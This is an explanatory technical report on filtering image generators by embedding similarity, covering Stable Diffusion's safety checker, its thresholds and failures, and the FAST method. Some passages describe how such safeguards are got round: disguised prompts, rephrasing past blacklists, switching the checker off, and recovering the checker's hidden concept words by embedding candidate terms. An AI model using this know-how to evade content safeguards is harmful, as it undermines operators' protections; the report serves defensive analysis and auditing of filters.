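# Filtering Generative Models by Similarity to Unwanted Concepts in Latent Space

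## What does it mean to measure similarity in a latent space?

A generative model is a program that produces new images, text or sound resembling its training examples. Operators of such models usually want to block some content, and one way is to compare vectors (lists of numbers). The operator stores a reference vector that represents the unwanted concept, converts each new request or image into a vector of the same kind, and rejects any whose vector is too close to the reference. The comparison takes place in a latent space, the space of vectors that a model uses to represent data internally, where similar items tend to lie close together.

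### How the models turn noise into images

*Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) treats generation as sampling. Pictures of a horse can be more or less plausible, but none is the single correct one, so training fits a probability distribution to the example pictures, and the model generates a new picture by sampling from that distribution. Lu divides generative models into those that build their output token by token, each token depending on the earlier ones, and those that transform random noise into data. Generative adversarial networks and diffusion models are both of the second kind, and most work on similarity filters concerns image models of that kind.

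A generative adversarial network (GAN), introduced by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, pairs two neural networks. The generator turns a vector of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. The discriminator takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data and not from the generator. The discriminator is trained to classify images correctly, and the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. After training, only the generator is needed, and it produces an image from a latent vector in a single pass. The face generator that Panda and AP (2023) fitted with a filter in *FAST* takes 512 numbers and outputs a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, or 196,608 numbers. A vector's position in the latent space, the space of possible inputs, affects what the image shows. When Goodfellow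 and colleagues moved in a straight line from one latent vector to another, the generator's handwritten digits changed gradually from one into the next.

Training a diffusion model means adding random noise to images and teaching a network to predict that noise. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps until an image remains. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) presents a system that needs less computation because it denoises a smaller grid of numbers instead of pixels. The system learns to compress images into such grids, and after the last denoising step it decodes the final grid into a picture in one pass. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which the denoising network uses at every step through cross-attention, a mechanism that weights the words of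 the prompt differently for each region of the image. Stable Diffusion, the best-known model of this design, typically uses CLIP's text encoder, as *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes. Many generators also strengthen the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt at each step and exaggerates the difference between the two results.

"The latent space" can mean several things, and a filter's quality depends on which one it uses. A GAN's latent vector determines most of the picture from the start. A diffusion model starts from a grid of noise that acquires content only over many steps, which is why Panda and AP suspect that their GAN method would need changes to work on diffusion models. The text encoder's vectors form another space, which describes the request, not the picture.

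### Embeddings and CLIP

An encoder turns each text, image or sound into a vector, called its embedding. A single number in an embedding doesn't necessarily mean anything on its own. The useful information is in how embeddings relate to one another, which depends on how the developers trained the encoder.

CLIP places texts and images in the same space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step compared every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, then adjusted both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the more than one billion mismatched pairs. The embedding of a phrase therefore ends up near the embeddings of images that the phrase describes.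 CLIP can classify a picture by embedding the candidate labels and picking the one nearest to the picture's embedding. It reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. A filter can use the same method to get a reference vector for images of a concept from the concept's name alone.

A concept's name alone can mislead, though. Radford and colleagues note that CLIP's text encoder cannot distinguish the bird from the machine when given only the word "crane". CLIP's training also doesn't set a similarity at which a concept counts as present, because the objective rewards true pairs for scoring higher than mismatched ones, and adding the same amount to every score would leave it unchanged. Anyone building a filter on CLIP has to find that value from data.

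### Angle and length

Write r for the reference vector and z for the vector of a new item. Their dot product, z · r, is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖z‖ is the length of z. Filters mostly use one of two scores:

cosine similarity = (z · r) / (‖z‖ ‖r‖)

projection similarity = (z · r) / ‖r‖

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Whatever their lengths, it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Projection similarity, the score that Panda and AP use, measures how far z extends along the direction of r, and is negative if z extends backwards. It equals the cosine multiplied by the length of z, so a long z can score high even at a wide angle to r.

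Take r = (1, 0) and two new vectors:

| New vector | Length | Cosine similarity | Projection similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (3, 4) | 5 | 0.6 | 3 |
| b = (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Cosine similarity ranks b first because b's direction is closer to r's, but projection similarity ranks a first because a extends further along r. A filter that rejects cosines above 0.7 blocks b and passes a, while one that rejects projections above 2 blocks a and passes b.

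The disagreement disappears when all new vectors have the same length. Some systems, such as *TIDIER* (2026), a method that monitors images as they form, ensure this by scaling every embedding to length 1. Newly sampled GAN latent vectors have nearly equal lengths even without scaling, since a vector of 512 independent standard normal numbers nearly always has a length near √512, about 22.6. The choice of score matters more for vectors that an encoder recovers from finished images, because their lengths aren't fixed in advance.

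### The common recipe

Most of these filters build a reference vector, score each new item against it, and reject the item if the score reaches a threshold. They differ mainly in how they build the vector, which can be the embedding of a word or phrase or can come from examples. In Panda and AP's method, a user marks some generated images as unwanted and others as acceptable. One of their constructions subtracts the average latent vector of the acceptable images from that of the unwanted ones. If the unwanted images show faces with hats and the acceptable ones show faces without, the subtraction cancels what the two groups have in common. The resulting vector represents the hat, along with anything that happens to go with hats in that sample.

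All this assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, tested this assumption on a GAN that generates faces. For each of five attributes (pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses), they trained a linear support vector machine to find a flat boundary between latent vectors with the attribute and those without. The attribute's direction is the boundary's normal, the vector at right angles to it. On 6,000 faces with clear-cut attributes, every boundary classified more than 95% correctly. On 480,000 random faces, accuracy ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose. A single direction thus works well for clear-cut cases but much less well for ambiguous ones, which a deployed filter will often have to classify. Directions can also overlap. Older people wear glasses more often, so a filter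 against one attribute may also catch some faces that only have the other.

### Three places for the check

A prompt check scores the embedding of the request before any image exists. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) blocks a prompt before it reaches the diffusion model, so a refusal takes very little computation. But the check uses only the prompt's text. The same prompt can yield quite different images from different starting noise, and the check must accept or reject them all together. Users can also try to evade it with a disguised prompt, which is worded so that the filter fails to recognise what they are requesting.

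An output check scores the finished image, as Stable Diffusion's own safety checker does. It does not depend on the wording of the request or require access to the generative model's internals. But the system has already done all the computation needed to generate the image, and the image alone may lack context that the prompt would have supplied.

*GuardPaint* (2026) observes that existing defences mostly protect these two boundaries of the process. An in-generation check works between them, on the model's intermediate state. *TIDIER* decodes a preview at each denoising step and embeds it with an image encoder. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) skips the preview and uses the difference between the model's outputs with and without the prompt, which classifier-free guidance already computes. Its detector decides after step 15 of 50, which cuts generation time by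 more than 60% for the requests it stops. Deciding earlier saves more time but leaves less of the picture to judge. In-generation checks need access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed service do not have. A GAN generates an image in a single pass, so it has no denoising steps to monitor, but its operator can score the latent vector before running the generator.

### Counting misses and false alarms

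Suppose a filter processes 100 unwanted and 1,000 harmless requests, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of unwanted items that the filter flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false refusal rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Even at 5%, most refusals can be mistakes if unwanted requests are rare. If one request in a thousand is unwanted, the same filter handling 100,000 requests stops 90 unwanted ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so about 98% of its refusals are mistakes.

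The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless items the testers choose. In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) trained a linear classifier on text embeddings that detected 94.5% of unsafe terms that were not in its training data. It wrongly flagged 3.4% of general harmless terms, but 27.0% of harmless terms from neighbouring subjects, such as combat sports and medical emergencies.

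Both rates change with the threshold, whereas AUC doesn't depend on any one threshold. AUC is the chance that a random unwanted item scores higher than a random harmless one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If two unwanted items score 0.9 and 0.6 and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the unwanted item scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Panda and AP describe the same quantity as the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false refusal rate as the threshold varies.

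A filter with a good AUC can still miss unwanted items or refuse harmless ones, depending on its threshold. With the five scores above, a threshold of 0.8 catches one of the two unwanted items and refuses nothing harmless, while a threshold of 0.5 catches both but refuses one of the three harmless items. Li and colleagues make this point about risk scores in general, and their main results give the detection rate at the threshold that refuses 5% of harmless prompts. Detection rates reported this way are easier to compare across filters, provided the harmless prompts are the same.

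### Blacklists and classifiers

The simplest alternative is a word blacklist. Liu and colleagues cite the image service Midjourney, which blocked prompts containing certain words, and note that users can get around such a list by rephrasing. A blacklist matches spelling, whereas a latent-space filter can also flag a synonym nobody listed if the encoder places it near the listed concept.

An ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples to sort items into safe and unsafe. It can also generalise beyond exact wording, but Liu and colleagues object that it needs a large annotated dataset and has to be retrained to block something new, such as the name of a newly elected president. In their own system, once they have trained a small layer on top of the text encoder, an operator can block a new concept by adding its embedding to a list.

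Mathematically the line between filter and classifier is thin. A linear classifier has a weight vector w and a constant c, and flags an item when w · z + c ≥ 0. Dividing by the length of w gives

(z · w) / ‖w‖ ≥ −c / ‖w‖

The left side is the projection similarity between z and w, and the right side is a threshold. Every linear classifier on embeddings is therefore a similarity filter with w as its reference vector, and Panda and AP use the normal of a support vector machine as this vector. A similarity filter is likewise a linear classifier, and Radford and colleagues describe CLIP's text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier from a description in words. *SafeGuider* (2025) is a borderline case, since it trains a lightweight classifier to score a single embedding per prompt, taken from the end-of-text token. In practice, the two approaches differ mostly in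 where the vector comes from. A similarity filter gets it from a phrase or a few dozen marked examples, while a trained classifier learns it from a large labelled dataset. A deep classifier with a curved boundary has no single reference vector.

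## How does Stable Diffusion's safety checker decide what to block?

The public release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 included an output filter that closely follows the common recipe. Its developers published the code but did not explain it or disclose the words behind its reference vectors. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reconstructed the rule from the code and recovered the words in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. They report that the developers added the filter to an earlier release for researchers only three days before the model became public.

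### From picture to score

After the diffusion model generates an image, a preprocessing step adjusts the pixel values so that their mean and variance resemble those of CLIP's training images. CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder then turns the image into an embedding of 768 numbers.

The checker stores 20 reference vectors, also of 768 numbers each. The developers computed each one in advance by embedding a word or short phrase with CLIP's text encoder. Seventeen represent content to block. The other three, which the code labels "special care", represent children. Matching a special-care vector doesn't by itself get a picture blocked, but it makes the checker apply stricter thresholds for the other 17.

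Hugging Face (2023), a company that hosts AI models and develops diffusers, a widely used library for running image generators, maintains the source code. A short function in it scales the picture's embedding and the reference vectors to length 1 and multiplies them, which gives 20 cosine similarities. The function's name, "cosine_distance", is misleading because its values are large for similar items, while a distance should be small.

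Each vector has its own threshold, but the thresholds that Rando and colleagues list hardly differ. Nine of the 17 are 0.19, five are 0.21, and the other three are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22. The special-care vectors have thresholds of 0.19, 0.20 and 0.22. The developers set these values by hand. *Add safety module functionality to readme*, which natolambert wrote and the developers accepted into the model's documentation, mentions a "hand-engineered weight" for each concept. A code comment in Bumblebee's *safety checker*, a separate version for the programming language Elixir, describes the thresholds the same way.

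A picture fails if it exceeds any one of the 17 thresholds, so each extra vector can only add refusals, both correct and mistaken. *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (Boykis) reproduces code from 2022 that replaces a failed picture with a black one and suggests trying another prompt or another seed, the number that fixes the starting noise. The code records which vectors the picture matched and by how much, but it returns only a yes or no, so a user who gets a black square can't tell what the checker detected.

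### The special-care adjustment

Write z for the picture's embedding, rᵢ for one of the 17 reference vectors and tᵢ for its threshold. The checker computes

sᵢ = cos(z, rᵢ) − tᵢ + a

and blocks the picture if any sᵢ, rounded to three decimals, is above 0. The adjustment a is normally 0. It becomes 0.01 if the picture exceeds the threshold of at least one special-care vector. Adding 0.01 to the score has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds by 0.01. Here is how that works for invented scores against a threshold of 0.19:

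| Cosine similarity | Special-care match? | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.185 | No | 0.185 − 0.19 = −0.005 | Passes |
| 0.185 | Yes | 0.185 − 0.19 + 0.01 = 0.005 | Blocked |
| 0.175 | Yes | 0.175 − 0.19 + 0.01 = −0.005 | Passes |

The adjustment does not accumulate, so a picture that matches all three special-care vectors gets the same 0.01 as a picture that matches one.

The paper by Rando and colleagues contradicts itself on this rule. The main text says, as above, that closeness to a special-care concept lowers the thresholds and makes the filter more aggressive. The pseudocode in the appendix reverses this by setting the adjustment to 0 after a special-care match and 0.01 otherwise, which would make the checker more lenient with pictures of children than with all others. The pseudocode also compares the special-care scores with the thresholds of the 17 blocked concepts,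 whereas the real code keeps a separate list of thresholds for the special-care concepts. The source code confirms the main text's version of the rule, as does Bumblebee, which adds 0.01 to the scores after a special-care match, under the comment "Use a lower threshold if an image has any sensitive concept".

Because of the rounding, a picture that exceeds a threshold by less than 0.0005 still passes. A second version of the check in the same file, for running the model in a format called ONNX, skips the rounding, so the two versions can give different results for borderline pictures.

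A more serious quirk affects operators who want a stricter filter. They can raise the starting value of the adjustment, as a comment in the code describes, though this also blocks more harmless pictures. But a special-care match sets the adjustment to 0.01 instead of adding 0.01 to the starting value. If an operator starts from 0.03, a special-care match lowers the adjustment to 0.01, which makes the filter looser in the cases where the developers wanted it tighter. An operator who raises the starting value therefore has to raise the special-care value as well.

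### Why the thresholds are near 0.2 and not near 1

A cosine of 0.19 corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees, which looks like a very poor match. One might expect the embeddings of a word and a picture of exactly what it describes to point in nearly the same direction, and the threshold to be 0.8 or 0.9.

A cosine as small as 0.19 can indicate similarity partly because random directions in a space of many dimensions usually have cosines close to zero. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036, so it almost never reaches 0.19. This is only a rough guide because embeddings aren't random directions.

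The main reason is that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy completely separate regions of the shared space. *Mind the Gap* (2022) was the first paper to describe this "modality gap", and it traces the gap to what it calls the cone effect. A neural network's outputs tend to crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions, even when the network is untrained and its inputs are random noise. CLIP's two encoders start with different random weights, so their outputs form two different cones before training, and training preserves the gap between them.

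Training can leave the gap in place because, as the previous section explained, CLIP's objective only rewards true pairs for scoring higher than mismatched ones. A toy example in three dimensions makes this concrete. Let the first two numbers describe the content and let the third record only whether the item is a picture or a text:

- a picture of a dog: (0.8, 0, 0.6)
- the word "dog": (0.8, 0, −0.6)
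- the word "car": (0, 0.8, −0.6)

All three vectors have length 1. The picture's cosine with "dog" is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, and its cosine with "car" is −0.36. "Dog" scores much higher than "car", but it still scores only 0.28 even though its content matches the picture's perfectly, so a filter with a threshold of 0.8 would never block anything in this space.

Real embeddings behave similarly. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) reports that matching pairs have higher cosines than non-matching ones, but still far below the ideal of 1. *Modest-Align* (2025) used CLIP to score image and caption pairs from four widely used datasets, and the scores concentrated around 30. These scores are cosines multiplied by a constant, usually 100 for CLIP, so a typical picture and its own caption have a cosine of about 0.3. The checker compares pictures with single words or short phrases,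 which describe a picture less completely than a caption does, so thresholds around 0.2 are plausible.

The checker's encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, also shows the gap. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) measured it in that encoder and five other models, using both the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding and the difference between the two distributions.

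Researchers still disagree about what causes the modality gap. According to the review in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), some studies attribute it to the cones that exist before training, while another found experimentally that neither the starting conditions nor differences in the data explain it. There is also evidence that the gap is a local minimum of the training objective, so moving the two groups slightly closer increases the loss. The review concludes that there is still no mechanistic explanation.

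For a filter, the size of the gap matters more than its cause. If useful scores only reach about 0.3, the special-care adjustment of 0.01 is noticeable, even though it looks small. An operator who switched to a different encoder, or built the reference vectors from example pictures instead of words, would also have to set all the thresholds again.

### What the vectors cover

Rando and colleagues found that all 17 blocked concepts concern nudity or sex. The checker did not block the violent pictures they generated, including some that showed children. It also let through other disturbing pictures with no sexual content, and it does not restrict realistic pictures of real people.

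The special-care vectors do not fix this, because they only lower the thresholds for the 17 concepts on the checker's list. A violent picture of a child is still unlikely to reach those thresholds.

This limit comes from the list, not the method. CLIP's text encoder can embed a phrase about violence as easily as one about nudity, and an operator could add that vector and a threshold for it without retraining. Someone would have to test whether one short phrase would separate violent pictures from, say, news photographs or film stills. A related system, Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, covers more. It steers the image away from an unwanted concept during denoising, and its default concept is a single long phrase that includes hate, violence, self-harm and illegal activity as well as nudity.

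Even within its own subject the checker is incomplete, and Rando and colleagues found that some sexually explicit images got past it.

### Harmless pictures that it blocked

The clearest mistake that Rando and colleagues report involves one well-known politician. They asked the model for pictures of him jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, using different seeds. The checker blocked 8 of 15 results, none of them explicit. When they replaced his name with that of another politician, an actress, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked nothing.

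Swimwear alone can't explain this, because the other people wore it too. The researchers found that pictures of this politician lie close to one of the more general of the 17 vectors, and every blocked picture exceeded that vector's threshold. Some were also close to two other vectors. CLIP may have learned from its training data to associate this man with the kind of words that appear near adult content. The paper shows the association but doesn't establish its source.

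With only 8 refusals in 15 attempts, the true refusal rate for this request could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 79%. The researchers also say they came across the case without a systematic search, so it can't be used to estimate how often the checker refuses harmless pictures. The case does show that whether the checker refuses a request can depend on who is in the picture.

The safety checker also wrongly blocked some abstract pictures that a Twitter user had shared. They showed neither children nor nudity, but they matched a special-care vector and at least one of the 17 blocked concepts. A false match with a special-care vector lowers the other thresholds by 0.01, which may block a picture that would otherwise have passed. The paper doesn't give the scores, so it is unclear whether these pictures would have passed without the adjustment.

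Ordinary users ran into similar refusals. Boykis got a black square when she asked for a picture with dolphins for a blog post, and could only guess that the image's embedding had landed near one of the sexual terms. In a forum thread, *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker*, a user reports the same for a toy cat flying a plane. These are anecdotes, and people are more likely to post about blocked images than about ones that came through normally. But *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) also leaves the checker out of an evaluation, citing its high false positive rate, and uses two other image classifiers instead.

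### The dispute over hidden words

The checker's vectors and thresholds are public, but its developers did not publish the words from which they computed the vectors. When Rando and colleagues contacted them before publication, the developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said they had wanted to spare users the explicit terms. In the documentation, natolambert gives a different reason, which is that hiding the concepts makes it less likely that someone will reverse-engineer the filter.

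The second reason turned out to be weak. An embedding hides a word only until someone guesses it, and the vocabulary of nudity and sex is limited. The researchers had the same encoder, so they embedded lists of candidate words and looked for a cosine of 1 with a stored vector. They recovered 15 of the 17 blocked concepts exactly and came very close on the other two. The computation took about a minute on a graphics card that rents for less than a dollar. They later learned that LAION, the organisation behind the model's training data, had already posted the list in plain words in a repository that the checker's documentation did not mention. That list confirmed their results, though it has five special-care concepts and the checker uses only three.

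Secrecy did make the filter harder to use responsibly. A developer building an app for children could not tell from the vectors that the checker ignores violence, and so had no reason to add a second filter for it. This is Rando and colleagues' main objection. They also point out that a hidden list could be used for censorship, since outsiders could not see whether it contained, for instance, a political topic. They cite an old principle of computer security that a system should remain secure even when everyone knows how it works. They think developers should document their filters openly and keep a public record of known failures.

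The wish to spare users explicit terms is harder to dismiss, and the researchers accept it as a valid point, though they find that the disadvantages outweigh it. In the discussion of natolambert's text, a user asked for at least broad hints about what the filter detects besides nudity. One sentence could have answered the question without explicit terms by saying that the checker looks for nudity and sexual content, is stricter with pictures of children, and does not look for violence. This would have shown developers what the filter did not cover while giving attackers very little beyond what the public code already revealed.

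The checker's documentation remained thin. Many fields in its model card, the standard information sheet for a published model, still contain "More information needed" (Ozoani, *stable diffusion safety checker*).

### Where the checker still runs in 2026

The checker is now used mainly with the older Stable Diffusion models. Hugging Face's *Text-to-image*, the documentation page for the standard Stable Diffusion pipeline in diffusers, lists the checker as one of the pipeline's components and shows that the setting requiring it is on by default. (A pipeline is the code that connects a model's parts and runs them in order.) In September 2026, the introductory example on Hugging Face's download page for diffusers still loaded Stable Diffusion 1.5, which comes with the checker. In August 2026, the example in Bumblebee's documentation loaded the checker with version 1.4.

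Later models come without the safety checker. A reply in the forum thread *SDXL Safety Checker* confirms that the diffusers pipeline for SDXL, a larger successor, does not include it, and explains how to add it. Users of Stable Diffusion 2.1 describe the same situation in *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, where the pipeline returned no safety result. Developers can add the checker themselves because it needs only the finished picture, and some do. For example, the copy of the Hugging Face code described above is part of an online demo by the company Sakana AI, whose generator is based on SDXL.

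By May 2026, Hugging Face's documentation marked the Safe Stable Diffusion pipeline, which has its own safety checker, as deprecated. The pipeline still works but no longer gets tests or changes. There is no sign of a similar decision about the original checker. Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the library's announcements, lists no removal of that checker in versions 0.42.0 and 0.42.1 of October 2026. Those versions add models including FLUX.3 and Kandinsky 6, and the notes do not mention a safety checker for either.

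As of November 2025, the checker's weights had not changed in more than three years, according to the file history of the *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* repository. The repository belongs to CompVis, the Munich research group that helped create Stable Diffusion. The weights contain the 17 vectors and their thresholds, so a pipeline that loads the checker from there still blocks nudity and sex by the 2022 values and still has no vector for violence. People who run the model on their own computers can also switch the checker off, as the user with the toy cat did, so it is a dependable safeguard only where an operator runs the model and controls the code.

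## Can an unwanted feature be learned from a few marked examples?

The 17 vectors in Stable Diffusion's checker came from words that someone had to choose. Panda and AP's method, Feature Aware Similarity Thresholding (FAST), instead derives both its reference vector and its threshold from a few dozen GAN images that a user has marked as unwanted or acceptable. Learning from images suits generators without a text encoder and features that are easier to show than to describe. The first version dates from 2023, and a revised one appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* in 2024.

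FAST is meant for a black-box GAN, where the person filtering it cannot see its weights or training data and so cannot retrain it. But the filter needs a latent vector for every image. Someone who generates the images from random vectors already has these, while someone who has only the images needs an inverter, a second network that estimates a latent vector from which the GAN would reproduce a given image. Panda and AP test both cases. They train the inverter by checking how well the image can be reconstructed from the estimated vector, so even the second case seems to require a generator that accepts vectors the user chooses. A service that returned images but did not accept vectors would be hard to filter this way.

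### From marks to a decision

Write m_u for the average latent vector of the unwanted images and m_a for that of the acceptable ones. In its simplest form FAST computes

r = m_u − m_a

score(z) = (z · r) / ‖r‖

T = ½ [score(m_u) + score(m_a)]

and blocks a new vector z if score(z) ≥ T. The score is projection similarity, and the threshold T is the midpoint between the two groups' average scores.

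Suppose the unwanted average is (3, 1) and the acceptable average is (−1, −2). The reference vector is then (4, 3), which has length 5. The unwanted average scores (12 + 3)/5 = 3 and the acceptable one scores (−4 − 6)/5 = −2, so the threshold is 0.5. A new vector (2, 0) scores 8/5 = 1.6, so FAST blocks it. The vector (0, 0.5) scores 1.5/5 = 0.3, so it passes.

In this form FAST is the same as a much older method, the nearest-mean classifier, which assigns each new item to the group whose average is closer. To see why, compare the squared distances from z to the two averages:

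‖z − m_a‖² − ‖z − m_u‖² = 2 z · r − (‖m_u‖² − ‖m_a‖²)

The bracket on the right equals r · (m_u + m_a). So z is at least as close to the unwanted average exactly when

z · r ≥ r · (m_u + m_a) / 2

Dividing both sides by ‖r‖ gives score(z) ≥ T, which is FAST's rule. In the example, (2, 0) is closer to the unwanted average (squared distance 2) than to the acceptable one (13), while (0, 0.5) is closer to the acceptable average (7.25) than to the unwanted one (9.25).

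Because the method is equivalent to a nearest-mean classifier, it works best when both groups form round clouds of the same size and occur equally often. It ignores the shape of the clouds, and its threshold doesn't account for how rare the unwanted feature is.

Panda and AP also try getting r by training a linear support vector machine on the marked vectors and using the normal of its boundary. Unlike an average, which gives every example equal weight, the boundary depends mainly on the examples closest to it. FAST keeps only the boundary's direction and again sets the threshold at the midpoint, so the method is no longer equivalent to choosing the nearest mean.

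### Forty examples instead of 14,000

The idea that a feature has a direction in a GAN's latent space is older than FAST. Shen and colleagues credit Radford, Metz and Chintala with first observing that arithmetic on latent vectors has meaningful effects on the images. Their system, InterFaceGAN, uses a support vector machine to find a direction n of length 1 for each attribute. It measures a vector's position along that direction by n · z, the score that FAST uses. Shen and colleagues wanted to edit faces, not block them. Adding a multiple of n to a latent vector makes the face older or puts glasses on it, depending on the attribute, and subtracting does the reverse.

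InterFaceGAN used far more data than FAST, whose main experiments use 20 unwanted and 20 acceptable images. Shen and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and used a trained network to score each one for every attribute. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and trained on the vectors for 70% of them (14,000 vectors).

A rough calculation shows that 40 examples give a poor estimate of a feature's direction. Suppose latent vectors consist of 512 independent standard normal numbers. An average of 20 such vectors is off by about 0.22 in each entry, and the difference between two such averages is off by about 0.32. Over 512 entries, these errors form a random vector of length 0.32 × √512, or about 7. The true difference between the groups has a length of only about 2 for a feature that appears in a tenth of the images and depends entirely on one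 direction. The reference vector would therefore point mostly in a random direction, and the AUC would be only about 0.65. With vectors of 100 numbers, the error shrinks to about 3, and the AUC could reach about 0.8.

### Results on faces and digits

Panda and AP tested FAST on two generators. The first was a DC-GAN, a small and early type of GAN, which turns 100 random numbers into handwritten digits like those in the MNIST dataset. The filter had to block 5s or 8s from this generator. The second was StyleGAN2, a much stronger face generator trained on the celebrity photographs of CelebA-HQ, where the unwanted features were bangs (hair cut across the forehead) and hats.

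Trained classifiers, rather than people, marked the images. They also provided the standard for what a human-level filter would have let through. The digit classifier was 99.07% accurate on its test set and the face classifier 91.93%, so some of the marks on faces were probably wrong.

For comparison, Panda and AP trained an ordinary classifier on the same 40 images. The classifier was an image network already trained on ImageNet, with three new layers on top. Each cell below gives the detection rate followed by the AUC.

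| Method | Bangs | Hats | Digit 5 | Digit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN's own vectors, difference of means | 91%, 0.90 | 77%, 0.84 | 69%, 0.69 | 71%, 0.72 |
| GAN's own vectors, support vector machine | 93%, 0.92 | 82%, 0.86 | 67%, 0.69 | 69%, 0.71 |
| Inverter, difference of means | 89%, 0.89 | 86%, 0.88 | 11%, 0.74 | 1%, 0.61 |
| Inverter, support vector machine | 94%, 0.93 | 74%, 0.85 | 55%, 0.83 | 11%, 0.68 |
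| Classifier | 20%, 0.69 | 27%, 0.45 | 19%, 0.45 | 35%, 0.53 |
| Classifier with altered copies of the images | 10%, 0.50 | 10%, 0.50 | 10%, 0.50 | 10%, 0.50 |

FAST detects most of the unwanted face images. It catches 89% to 94% of images with bangs, depending on the version, compared with 20% for the classifier. Digits are harder. With the inverter, the detection rate on digits can be very low even when FAST ranks the images fairly well, which suggests the threshold is badly placed. Panda and AP recommend the inverter with the support vector machine as the best version overall. That fits the bangs results, but on digits FAST catches more with the GAN's own vectors.

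The results on digits roughly match the calculation above. A perfectly linear feature would allow an AUC of about 0.8, and the GAN's own vectors reach 0.69 to 0.72, probably because a digit doesn't lie neatly on one side of a flat boundary. The face results are far better than the 0.65 that the calculation gives for vectors of 512 numbers, so those numbers were probably not independent standard normals. The likely explanation is that the vectors came from W, the space of second vectors that StyleGAN computes from its random input before it generates the image. Vectors in W need not follow a normal distribution, and if they vary mostly along a few directions, an average of 20 contains much less noise. Panda and AP mention that W separates features better than the random input does, but don't specify which space they used for the faces.

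Marking more images helps a little. With the GAN's own vectors and the difference of means, the AUC for digit 5 rises from 0.69 to 0.72 with 40 images per group and 0.75 with 60, while the detection rate stays at 68% or 69%. For bangs, the AUC rises from 0.90 to 0.93.

### A weak opponent and a missing column

The comparison with the classifier overstates FAST's advantage. An AUC of 0.45 is worse than guessing, so the classifier had learned nothing useful about hats or digit 5. This may be because Panda and AP trained it with a learning rate of 0.07, which is 35 times the rate they used, with the same optimiser, for the accurate face classifier. A linear classifier on the ImageNet network's features would have been a fairer baseline, since it has few parameters to fit and works much like FAST. The experiments show that FAST can learn bangs from 40 images, but they don't show that an ordinary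 classifier can't do the same.

The paper's claims about data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of each image, also don't match its results. Panda and AP made 64 variations of every marked image by rotating, blurring and distorting it. They write that this "significantly improves accuracy", with notable gains in AUC. But in their results, the classifier's detection rate fell to 10% and its AUC became 0.50 on all four tasks. That AUC is a gain only where it had been below chance, and for bangs it is a large drop from 0.69.

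The remark about accuracy refers to a column in the 2023 version that Panda and AP dropped from the 2024 revision. The column showed accuracy, the share of all images that a filter classifies correctly, and augmentation did raise it, from 41% to 97% for bangs. But if the unwanted feature is rare, a filter can be 97% accurate by letting nearly everything through.

That column also gives a lower bound on false refusals, which neither version reports directly. Accuracy is a weighted average of the share of unwanted images that the filter blocks and the share of harmless ones that it passes, so if the first share is higher than the accuracy, the second must be lower. For bangs, FAST's detection rate was always higher than its accuracy, which was 71% to 81% depending on the version. It therefore blocked more than 19% to 29% of the harmless faces. For digit 5, the GAN's own vectors with the difference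 of means gave an accuracy of 60%, so the filter blocked more than 40% of the other digits.

If the figures for the classifier with augmentation are right, bangs were also rare in the test. A filter that catches 10% of them can reach 97% accuracy only if at most about 3% of the faces have them. At that rate, more than four in five of the faces that FAST blocked would have had no bangs.

Rarity also makes another of the paper's measures less reliable. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. Panda and AP compared the images that passed each filter with those that passed the accurate classifier. The classifier with augmentation had the best FID for bangs, 0.08, even though it missed 90% of the images with bangs. The four versions of FAST in the table above scored between 2.5 and 9.9. When few images are unwanted, a filter that blocks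 almost nothing leaves nearly the right mixture, while one that blocks many harmless faces changes it.

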